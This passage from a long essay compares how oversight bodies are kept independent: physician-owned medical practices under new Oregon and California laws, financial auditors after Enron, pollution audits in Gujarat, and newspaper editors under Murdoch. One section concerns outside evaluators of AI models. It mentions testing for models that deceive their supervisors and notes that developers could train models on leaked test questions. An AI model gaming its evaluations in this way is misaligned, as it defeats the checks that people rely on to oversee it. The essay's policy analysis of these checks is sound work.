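Both laws let companies advise on the decisions they may not make. In Oregon, a company may give guidance on budgets, staff, property and contracts with insurers, as long as the practice makes the final decision. California requires the doctor to keep "ultimate responsibility" for the decision or to approve it.

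Oregon deals most directly with the friendly physician. Nobody who works for the management company may hold a majority of the practice's shares, alone or together with colleagues. The legislature at first also barred people from taking the company's money to manage the practice, but it deleted that clause in the amending bill. It kept narrow exceptions, including one for certain doctor-led companies that existed before 2024. *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) adds that only the practice's licensed shareholders or directors can now vote out a doctor who serves as a director or officer, unless there is a specific cause for removal, such as fraud.

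An Oregon agreement may still restrict a transfer of shares for causes such as death, incapacity, a suspended licence or an indictment for fraud. The text published in Counsel Stack's *§ 676.555* also includes breach of the management contract, and it sets no limit on the management fee. The invented practice above would miss a payment as soon as its revenue fell, so a company could keep the owner permanently close to a breach by setting its fee high enough. A court might treat this as the "de facto control" that the law also forbids, but a doctor would have to sue to get a ruling.

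Oregon still allows non-compete clauses for doctors who own at least 1.5% of the business and for those who don't treat patients. A practice that has spent the equivalent of a fifth of a doctor's salary on recruiting and training them can also enforce one for up to three years from the date of hiring, or five in areas short of doctors. Gagging clauses can bind a doctor who has left, but they can't stop the doctor from honestly reporting lawbreaking to the authorities.

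California's law mostly turns the medical board's existing guidance into a statute. Mondaq's *California Codifies Restrictions on Corporate Practice of Medicine* predicts that investors with good legal advice will do business much as before. The law covers contracts that "would enable" an investor to interfere, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone actually interfered. The Attorney General argues that the ban on controlling who is hired and fired already covers the right to replace an owner. The new law doesn't cover management companies owned by their founders, but the older corporate-practice doctrine still does.

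Vermont passed a similar law that took effect in July 2026 and lets doctors sue. Proposals failed in North Carolina, Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington.

### Oregon's first test

In February 2026 PeaceHealth, a nonprofit hospital system, announced that it would replace Eugene Emergency Physicians with ApolloMD, a management company from Atlanta. The local group of 41 clinicians had staffed PeaceHealth's emergency departments for 35 years. PeaceHealth pointed to the strain on its largest emergency department, where visits had risen from about 55,000 in 2024 to a projected 80,000, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against private equity investors. The local doctors alleged that PeaceHealth had begun looking for a replacement after they accused a hospital executive of trying to influence patient care.

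ApolloMD couldn't treat patients in Oregon itself. Days after the announcement, according to the doctors' motion, it registered Lane Emergency Physicians at its own Atlanta address. The sole owner was Dr. Johne Chapman, who lived in Illinois and had been ApolloMD's "Medical Director of the Year". ApolloMD maintained that this was lawful. Becker's Hospital Review's *ED physicians sue to block PeaceHealth-ApolloMD contract* reports ApolloMD's position that a doctor owned the local entity, which made the clinical decisions, while ApolloMD would only handle tasks such as billing and recruiting.

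The hearing revealed that ApolloMD and Chapman's company had no written contracts with each other. This might have been a way around the statute, which defines a management company as one that works "under a written agreement". Judge Mustafa Kasubhai said the lack of written contracts had let ApolloMD conceal its control, and he called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink", as reported in *Federal judge in Eugene says ApolloMD officials were dishonest under oath* (Eckert, 2026). A hospital official had testified that ApolloMD had a "playbook" for running emergency departments, and the judge reasoned that if the playbook belonged to ApolloMD, the team did too.

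He also said that Chapman and ApolloMD's chief executive had lied under oath. Two days later, before closing arguments, PeaceHealth and the local doctors reached an agreement that left ApolloMD out. OPB's *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan, signals a reunion* (2026) reports that they were negotiating a three-year contract for two of the hospitals. Kasubhai insisted that his spoken findings were part of the record, but he had not issued a written opinion. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon's new medical law has teeth* (2026), he added, "There are ways to perform as an MSO in Oregon."

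The law worked quickly here, but under unusually good conditions. The doctors who sued stood to lose their contract, had the governor's sympathy and could use the hospital's public statements as evidence. Most friendly-physician arrangements have no such rival to challenge them. Oregon's statute lets a doctor or practice sue a management company with which it has a contract, so the clearest right to sue often belongs to the friendly physician, who has the least reason to use it. The Eugene doctors had no contract with ApolloMD, and the settlement left it unclear how far outsiders like them can rely on that clause.

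An earlier draft of Oregon's law would have made violations an unlawful trade practice, which the state could have pursued. The enacted section on management companies mentions only private suits, although Elliott and colleagues describe the attorney general as having power to enforce it. If they are wrong, the state depends on injured doctors to enforce its strict rules.

### Prices, staffing and patients

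Much of the best research compares businesses that investors bought with similar ones they didn't, before and after the purchase. This accounts for trends that affected both groups, but not for other changes that coincided with the purchase.

The 11% price rise in dermatology and two other specialties comes from a study of this kind by Yashaswini Singh and colleagues. They matched 578 practices that private equity firms bought between 2016 and 2020 with 2,874 that stayed independent of them. The California Attorney General also cites a study that found prices rose 70% in neonatology, the care of newborn babies, after physician management companies moved in.

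Two studies by Sneha Kannan and colleagues used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to study hospitals. The first compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar ones. At the purchased hospitals, complications acquired during a stay, such as falls and infections from intravenous lines, rose by 25.4% relative to the comparison group, or about five extra cases per 10,000 stays. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, perhaps because the hospitals began treating younger patients and transferring more patients elsewhere.

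The second study, from 2025, covered 49 purchased hospitals, 293 others and more than a million emergency visits. Deaths in the emergency department rose by about 13% at the purchased hospitals, or seven per 10,000 visits. Spending on emergency staff salaries fell by 18% over the same period, which may explain the increase in deaths.

Atul Gupta and colleagues estimated that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by 11%. The researchers used how far patients lived from a private equity-owned home to account for the possibility that sicker patients chose those homes.

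Alexander Borsa and colleagues reviewed 55 studies from eight countries and found that costs usually rose, while the effects on quality were mixed, with more evidence of harm than of improvement. Hannon (2026) argues in *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger* that the evidence that private equity and management companies drive up costs is weak, and blames hospital mergers and past policy instead. Mergers probably explain much of the national rise in prices, but they can't easily explain why prices rose faster at the practices investors bought than at similar practices they didn't buy.

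All this research measures ownership, though, and doesn't isolate the failure of the firewall. An investor can raise prices by bargaining harder with insurers without changing any clinical decisions. Hospitals and nursing homes can lose nurses to budget cuts even when doctors are free to treat patients as they think best. The studies of physician practices come closer, but they don't record who could replace the owner or how the company set its fee.

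A better test would compare practices with the same kind of investor but different contracts. Oregon may provide one, since until 2029 some of its practices will operate under the new rules and others under their old agreements. The comparison would be imperfect, because the practices under the new rules will mostly be newer.

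## Auditing: who hires and pays the person who checks

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, and an outside accounting firm must check them. The audit is for investors, but the company picks and pays the auditor. It can replace an auditor who causes too much trouble, much as a management company can replace the physician who owns a medical practice on paper. The protected decision is the audit opinion, a signed statement on whether the accounts are fair.

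### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 the energy trader Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen.

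In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive but thought the fees it paid them could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen who had objected to some of its transactions, and Andersen took him off the Enron account. That November Enron admitted overstating several years' profits by almost $600 million in total, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

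*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, cites Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. But Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned less than 1% of its worldwide revenue from Enron. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built a career on Enron, and losing the client would have hurt him and the Houston office far more than the firm. A cap on the share of an auditor's revenue that may come from one client, a common safeguard, would have missed this dependence.

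### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was meant to make auditors more independent without changing who pays them. The table matches the Act's main rules to the channels of influence they address.

| Rule | Channel it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor may not sell its client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems | Pay and ownership | Tax advice and other services, if the client's audit committee approves |
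| The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over after five years | Pay and ownership, since one client can make a partner's career | The firm keeps the client |
| A firm may not audit a company if one of its top executives or finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year | Pay and ownership, in the form of a future job | Junior jobs, and senior ones after the wait |
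| A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Appointment and dismissal; budget and staff | The money is still the company's, and managers still deal with the auditor every day |
| Executives may not coerce or mislead the auditor | Information | The auditor still depends on records that managers keep |
| A new oversight board sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms | The power to write the rules, which the profession had held | Politicians can weaken or abolish the board |

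The last rule created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members are appointed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A compulsory levy, mostly on public companies, funds the board, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold the money. Inspections also give audit partners a reason to resist pressure from clients, because a partner who yields may have to justify the audit to an outside inspector.

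Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it. The European Union has since required listed companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years. A new firm has no past opinions to defend, but it knows less about the business and still wants to be reappointed.

The Act doesn't protect the oversight board from Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill.

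### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company hires and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1995 farmers there sued the government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste in an irrigation canal. The state's high court responded by requiring heavily polluting factories to get yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

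The scheme already had several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator had to renew every two years and could withdraw for false reporting. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years running. Yet factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

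In 2009 and 2010 Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
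3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings at unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also made surprise visits to the factories that were under the old rules, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what actually came out of the pipes and chimneys in both groups.

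Under the old rules, the auditors made up many of their results. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some cheating continued, and auditors still put 39% of factories in the band just below the particle limit when 14% belonged there. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new ones, so the improvement can't be explained only by honest auditors signing up for the new system.

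The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings normally vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11, although they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

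Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit could therefore expect little trouble even from an honest report, which suggests that accurate audits change behaviour only when someone is willing to act on them.

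Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. One clue is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still fake them. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor may risk getting caught in an occasional back-check to keep a reputation for leniency. And an auditor assigned at random can still take a bribe.

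Gujarat nonetheless adopted only some of the package. Its 2015 guidelines fixed the fees and, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, required random assignment. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the on-site back-checks still hadn't started and that officials were reviewing the reports instead. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suspects a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The regulator therefore left out the part most likely to catch a bribe, and we can't tell from the trial how well the rest works without it.

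Cost alone is a weak reason not to adopt the full system. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $1,300 extra per factory and brings benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but kept letting factories certify themselves.

### Consulting fees and honest bias

Congress banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, on the theory that auditors go easy on clients who buy them. This has been hard to confirm. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies buying more consulting from their auditors were more likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts or narrowly beat them, which can be a sign of manipulated figures. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors with high consulting fees were no less willing to warn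 that a client might go out of business.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for internal audit or for designing computer systems, two of the services Congress had just banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the business. Higher fees for miscellaneous other services were associated with more corrections.

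These studies compare companies that chose to buy different services, so they can't show whether consulting causes bad audits. They also can't measure the effect of the audit fee itself, because the client pays one to every auditor in them. Consulting may have added only a little to auditors' existing dependence on their clients.

Don Moore, Max Bazerman and George Loewenstein, who study how people make decisions, think the usual picture of a corrupt auditor is misleading, because people tend to read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them and then sincerely believe their conclusion. Accounting leaves room for this because it involves many judgment calls, such as how much of what customers owe will ever be paid. In one of their experiments, in which no money changed hands, professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined working for the company were about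 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

If they are right, penalties for fraud won't help much, because an auditor who doesn't notice their own bias has no reason to fear punishment. Disclosing a conflict of interest may even make the bias worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the estimates were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

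The Gujarat trial is encouraging but doesn't fully answer this argument. An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows the reading is made up. Better incentives stopped much of that deliberate cheating, in a setting where a second measurement could expose it. It is less clear whether they would help as much when an honest expert has to interpret an ambiguous result, such as a few worrying answers from an AI model.

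### How audit firms got around the rules

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, cheated on inspections of its audits after doing badly in earlier ones. From 2015 to 2017, its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect, including from a former inspector whom KPMG had hired. They then reviewed the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors came. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered cheating by auditors on internal training tests.

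The Act made auditors wait before taking senior jobs with a client, but the leak came through people who moved between the inspectorate and the firms it inspected. Gujarat's back-checks also depended on surprise, so a leaked schedule would have ruined them.

Other firms broke the independence rules more directly. In 2019 PwC agreed to pay $7.9 million over improper services for 15 audit clients. For one client, it had helped design and install financial reporting software, and had described banned work as something else when seeking the audit committee's approval. In 2021 Ernst & Young paid $10 million because its partners had obtained confidential information from a company's chief accounting officer while competing for the audit. The audit committee was officially choosing the auditor, but the accounting officer was secretly helping one candidate. In both cases the committee could protect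 the auditor's independence only if people told it the truth.

Private equity firms are now buying into accounting, an arrangement the rules were not written for. State laws generally require licensed accountants to own most of any firm that issues audit opinions, so investors split the business in two, much as they do with medical practices. Accountants keep the audit firm, while the investors buy into a second company that does the tax and consulting work and supplies the audit firm with staff, offices and software. TowerBrook did this with EisnerAmper in 2021, and New Mountain Capital with Grant Thornton in 2024.

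Accounting partnerships have some good reasons to want investors' money. They need expensive technology, which partners have traditionally had to pay for out of their own profits. But the split again exposes auditors to commercial pressure through their pay and budgets. Audit partners may hold shares in the investor-owned company, and that company can cut the staff an audit depends on. The investor may also own dozens of other businesses, some with ties to the firm's audit clients.

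Splitting a firm remains legal. In 2022 the SEC's acting chief accountant warned that the independence rules might apply to both halves of a split firm, and in some cases to the investor and its other companies. In March 2025 the ethics committee of the American Institute of CPAs asked for comments on updating its own rules for these structures. Regulators have thus focused on whom a split firm may audit and have done less about who controls the audit firm's budget. Experience in medicine suggests that control of the budget is the more serious problem.

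### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Outside evaluators test whether an AI model can, for example, deceive the people supervising it or help somebody make a biological weapon. The decision to protect is what they report finding. Developers choose most of the evaluators who get access to a model before its release, and negotiate a separate, usually confidential contract with each. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice lets developers decide when to have one. The European Union's code of practice is firmer and requires developers who sign it to use independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones.

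Philanthropists and developers pay for most of this work. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay and refuses any funding that depends on the results.

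Refusing a fee removes one means of pressure on an evaluator, but the developer can still choose or drop the evaluator by granting or denying access to its next model. Losing that access could hurt a small organisation whose reputation rests on testing the newest systems as much as losing a client would. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings to keep their access.

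Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025 METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a standard called AEF-1. The standard prohibits payment that depends on the results. It also requires that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and that they be free to choose their own methods. Other provisions cover access, the reporting of methods and the protection of sensitive information.

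AEF-1 deals reasonably well with crude pressure over pay, but it relies on disclosure for subtler conflicts, and the coin experiment suggests that disclosure is a weak remedy. It also lets the developer choose the evaluator, and the evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, as American accountants did before 2002. Brundage and colleagues want something like the PCAOB for AI, with the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that could sell the audits they recommend, so they have a financial interest in the proposal, but it would also subject those organisations to inspection.

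Brundage and colleagues discuss three other ways to pay for audits: insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator, but they don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. (The Gujarat trial is one of the few studies.) They say that their two highest levels of audit, which would involve years of continuous access, need stricter independence than the rest, and that at the first of these the money must not come from the developer. They loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months, and several million dollars a year for the most thorough kind, which are small sums for a large AI company.

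Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum gathering the first money from its founding members. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, but in Gujarat the factories didn't run the pool or choose the auditors. If the developers' own association did both, a developer would no longer pay its evaluator directly, but developers as a group would still control which evaluators got work.

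Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of evaluation, and they specialise. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so swapping them at random would make little sense. An outside body could still choose among the few organisations qualified for each job, which would stop developers from picking a lenient one.

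Back-checks are also harder to interpret for AI. The engineering colleges used the same instruments as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. But two competent AI evaluators can get quite different results because they set up the test slightly differently or received slightly different versions of the model. A second evaluator could still catch made-up or careless results by repeating a random sample of the first one's tests under the same conditions, though this wouldn't show whether the first evaluator had run the right tests.

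### Access, publication and shares

An honest, well-paid evaluator can still miss a danger if the developer doesn't provide enough access. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users get. The few with more access usually had at most a few weeks with a model before its release, and often only days. Some had slow connections or models that changed during the test. OpenAI notes that many evaluations used to treat a model as a chatbot and judge its answer to a question, but models can now use tools and keep track of information over many steps. These abilities take longer to test properly.

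Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest using secure rooms, monitored computers and confidentiality agreements, as companies do when they let a possible buyer inspect their records. If a developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the evaluator should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. SecureBio says in its public reports when it had too little access to judge a model properly.

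METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which now assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, should see far more than they could through a public connection. But Andersen's auditors worked inside Enron too, and if Moore and his colleagues are right, an evaluator who spends months alongside friendly engineers may gradually come to share their views. Rotating the individual evaluators, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for audit partners, would help, but it would also send away people who have just learned how the company works.

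Auditors also have to keep information from the developer. A developer that sees the test questions can train the model to pass them, much like KPMG having the list of its upcoming inspections. SecureBio keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do suspiciously better on its other questions. It reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't work on particular questions, and it forbids companies from training on any part of its tests.

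An auditor's access to sensitive information can conflict with its freedom to publish. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. A developer with that power could block an unwelcome finding, although METR's disclosure let readers know that the power existed. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance, but they may only flag confidential business information for removal, not bad results. SecureBio also says whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions.

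A company can also let the evaluator judge what it has cut from a report. METR read an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's safety reports and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This protects real secrets and makes it harder for the company to hide embarrassing facts by calling them secret. Some developers disclose much less. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so nobody can ask them whether they agree with its account.

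Many of the people best qualified to evaluate AI models used to work for developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. A complete ban might leave too few experts, and former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. Lead auditors may still own shares indirectly through an index fund.

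An AI company can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic took a small stake in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI's main rival now partly owns one of the organisations assessing OpenAI from the inside. The stake is probably too small to affect Goodfire's work, but a rule that covers only the shares evaluators hold would miss it.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no ties to the company. They admit that the lead auditor might then only put their name on the report while a subcontractor does all the real work and makes the judgments. To prevent this, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

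## Newspapers: protected editors and limits on owners

Newsrooms need different protections against advertisers and owners, though journalists often speak of a single wall. An owner can keep the sales department away from reporters because both work for the owner, but nobody in the company can keep the owner away, since the owner hires the editor, sets the budget and can repeal any house rule. A paper can therefore have strict rules about advertisers and no protection against its owner.

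### Advertisers

Newspapers usually protect their reporting from advertisers by having sales staff answer to a commercial manager and reporters to an editor. Nobody who sells advertising space may give a reporter instructions.

The separation between news and business can also fail at the level of management. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times published a special magazine issue about a new sports arena, the Staples Center, after the paper's managers had agreed to share the issue's profits with the arena. The journalists who produced the issue didn't know about the deal. No salesperson had told them what to write, but the deal had made their employer a business partner of the arena they were covering. More than 300 of the paper's journalists signed a protest, and the publisher apologised.

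Advertisers seem to have some influence on coverage even where there is no evidence of an order. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006) studied which mutual funds five American publications recommended between 1997 and 2002. When funds had similar returns, costs and size, the three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend those whose companies had recently advertised with them. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, which depended much less on mutual fund advertising, showed no such pattern. The bias probably cost readers little, because the favoured funds later did about as well as the ones they displaced.

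*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examines how over a hundred American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had bought more advertising from them over the previous two years, and the gap was largest for the most dangerous defects. Readers' tastes can't easily explain this, because manufacturers tend to advertise where they have many customers, who should want more news of recalls. Competition from other newspapers reduced the bias, while competition from websites for advertising increased it.

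### Trusts and special shares

Having no commercial owner gives a newspaper the most thorough protection from commercial control. In 1936 John Scott, whose family owned what is now The Guardian, gave the paper to a trust, partly to avoid inheritance taxes that might have forced a sale. The Scott Trust, which became a company in 2008, appoints the editor and asks for little more than that the paper carry on in the same spirit as before. Its endowment of more than £1 billion lets the paper survive years of losses.

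A trust still has an owner's power over decisions that aren't editorial, including whether to sell a paper. In December 2024, journalists at The Guardian and its sister paper, The Observer, went on strike to try to stop the trust from selling The Observer to Tortoise Media, a much younger company. The trust sold it anyway, citing Tortoise's promise of £25 million in new investment.

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, has one special share alongside its ordinary shares. Trustees hold it through a separate company and have no part in running the business. If an outsider tries to acquire 15% or more of the votes, the trustees can outvote all the other shareholders. Reuters created the share when it joined the stock market in 1984, so that no single owner could dominate it. When the Thomson family's company later wanted to merge with Reuters, the trustees could have refused,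 but they made an exception because they judged that Reuters would be safer inside a stronger business. The family now owns about 70% of the shares.

The family that controls The New York Times also relies on a special class of shares, which protects the paper from other investors but not from the family. People have compared Anthropic's share classes to this arrangement.

### Two sets of promises from one buyer

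When a newspaper already has a commercial owner, or is about to get one, journalists usually have to settle for promises. Rupert Murdoch made detailed promises twice, when his company bought The Times of London and The Sunday Times in 1981 and when it bought Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. The table compares what Times Newspapers (1981) announced with News Corporation's *Agreement*.

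| | The Times and The Sunday Times, 1981 | The Wall Street Journal, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardians | Independent directors, later six, on the board of the papers' holding company | A committee of five outsiders, each paid $100,000 a year |
| Who picks new guardians | The existing ones must approve them | The committee, though the company may object on reasonable grounds |
| Editors' jobs | A majority of the guardians must agree to any appointment or removal | The committee must approve appointments, removals and any change to the job that could force an editor out |
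| News and opinion | No instructions from the owner or managers | The editors decide |
| Advertising | Editors may refuse any advertisement | Editors control how advertisers use their staff |
| Budget | The board sets it after consulting the editors | The company sets it after discussion, and its decision is final |
| Disputes | The guardians arbitrate | Editors may appeal to the committee, whose ruling binds the company |

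Criminal law backed the British promises. Murdoch already owned two tabloids, so the government would normally have waited for a report from its monopolies commission. The trade secretary, John Biffen, approved the sale without one and imposed eight conditions instead. According to *Media Policy*, from the Leveson public inquiry into the British press, only the trade secretary could allow changes to the conditions on editorial independence, and anyone knowingly involved in a breach of any condition faced up to two years in prison.

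The American agreement was a contract, but the committee could sue to enforce it and hire lawyers and investigators at the company's expense. According to CJR's *Conflicts at Dow Jones*, the Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, had first proposed going further by giving directors from outside News Corporation the sole right to hire and fire the top editors. Murdoch refused to let the family control the committee. Fortune's *Inside the Wall Street Journal's editorial shuffle* (2008) quotes him as saying he couldn't "put down $5 billion of my shareholders money" and not run the business. His shareholders did bear the risk, and a buyer may not want a failing paper it can't change.

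### How Harold Evans left The Times

Murdoch chose Harold Evans to edit The Times. Evans had run The Sunday Times for 14 years. He had also served on the committee that extracted the promises, and had publicly called them as wide as any editor could ask for.

In the Leveson Inquiry's *Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012), Evans testified that Murdoch was a good owner for six months. Then the economy worsened, Margaret Thatcher's government became unpopular, and Murdoch wanted the paper to support it. The managing director rebuked Evans for printing official figures that showed the recession continuing after the chancellor had declared it over. Murdoch also began sending for Evans's staff. When one columnist objected to talking without Evans there, Murdoch replied that Evans's absence was the reason for the conversation.

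Evans says he spent twelve months asking for a budget and never got one. The promises let an editor hire and spend freely within a budget, so without one he had no freedom to spend. Managers could question every expense and still accuse him of overspending, and by the end he needed written permission to send a reporter to a fire.

The independent directors resisted Murdoch more than one might expect. When his company tried to move ownership of the two titles out of the company they supervised, they forced him to reverse it. One director, Lord Robens, told Evans that Murdoch had asked them to approve Evans's resignation and that they had refused. Another, Edward Pickering, was less helpful. When Evans asked him for protection, Pickering reminded him that he had worked for Lord Beaverbrook, a famously dictatorial press owner, and Evans understood that he should look for help elsewhere.

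In March 1982 Evans's deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, and the managing editor both offered to resign. According to the London Review of Books' *Cross Words*, Murdoch turned them down, asked Evans to resign instead and chose Douglas-Home to replace him. Evans refused for several days. A press report from that week, preserved by Papers Past, says the independent directors were arranging a special meeting. But on 15 March the company confirmed that Evans had resigned, so the directors had only his successor to approve. Time's *Evans is out in London* put his reported payoff at about $450,000 and said the settlement reportedly required him to stay silent.

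Murdoch gave a different account in the Leveson Inquiry's *Morning Hearing on 25 April 2012* (2012). He testified that the home editor, Fred Emery, had warned him of a staff "insurrection" against Evans, and that he had never given instructions to the editor of either paper. Emery denied using that word and insisted that Murdoch had called the promises worthless, which Murdoch denied. Some staff were certainly unhappy with Evans, who conceded that the paper was in chaos. Evans's deputy was also trying to leave, and an owner might reasonably want to replace an editor in that position.

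Two weeks after the resignation, an opposition MP asked Biffen whether his conditions had held. According to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament's debates, Biffen replied that nobody had broken them, because Evans "was under no obligation to resign" and could have taken his case to the directors. This was true but incomplete. The directors' veto over dismissal worked, since Murdoch asked for their agreement and didn't get it. But the protection had failed earlier, when managers withheld the budget and Murdoch bypassed the editor, and neither the directors nor the government made him stop. Evans believed that four directors supported him and that he could have stayed, but he no longer wanted to work under those circumstances.

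The threat of prison made little difference, because the minister who would have had to complain of a breach had also approved the sale, and prison was a drastic penalty for failing to provide a budget.

The same thing happened again thirty years later, when James Harding resigned as editor of The Times in December 2012, explaining that the owner had made clear it wanted someone else. The company chose John Witherow, the editor of The Sunday Times, to replace him. The independent directors withheld their approval, so the company made Witherow acting editor, and they approved him as editor some months later. In its *Statement on appointment of The Times editor*, News UK said it had made the interim appointment because the papers' finances were very difficult and they needed strong leadership in the meantime.

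The government has since released the company from the promises. UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022) records that looser undertakings replaced the original conditions in 2019 and that the company applied to end those too in 2021. The minister, Nadine Dorries, reasoned that the news industry had changed a great deal and that the release would probably do little harm to the range of opinion in the press. Both editors supported the release, Press Gazette reports, because the company planned to write their independence into their contracts. An editor can enforce such a contract but can also agree to end it. Press Gazette's *Directors purge Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch legal undertakings end* adds that the company proposed replacing the six directors with a committee of at least three people.

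### How the Journal's committee learned that its editor had gone
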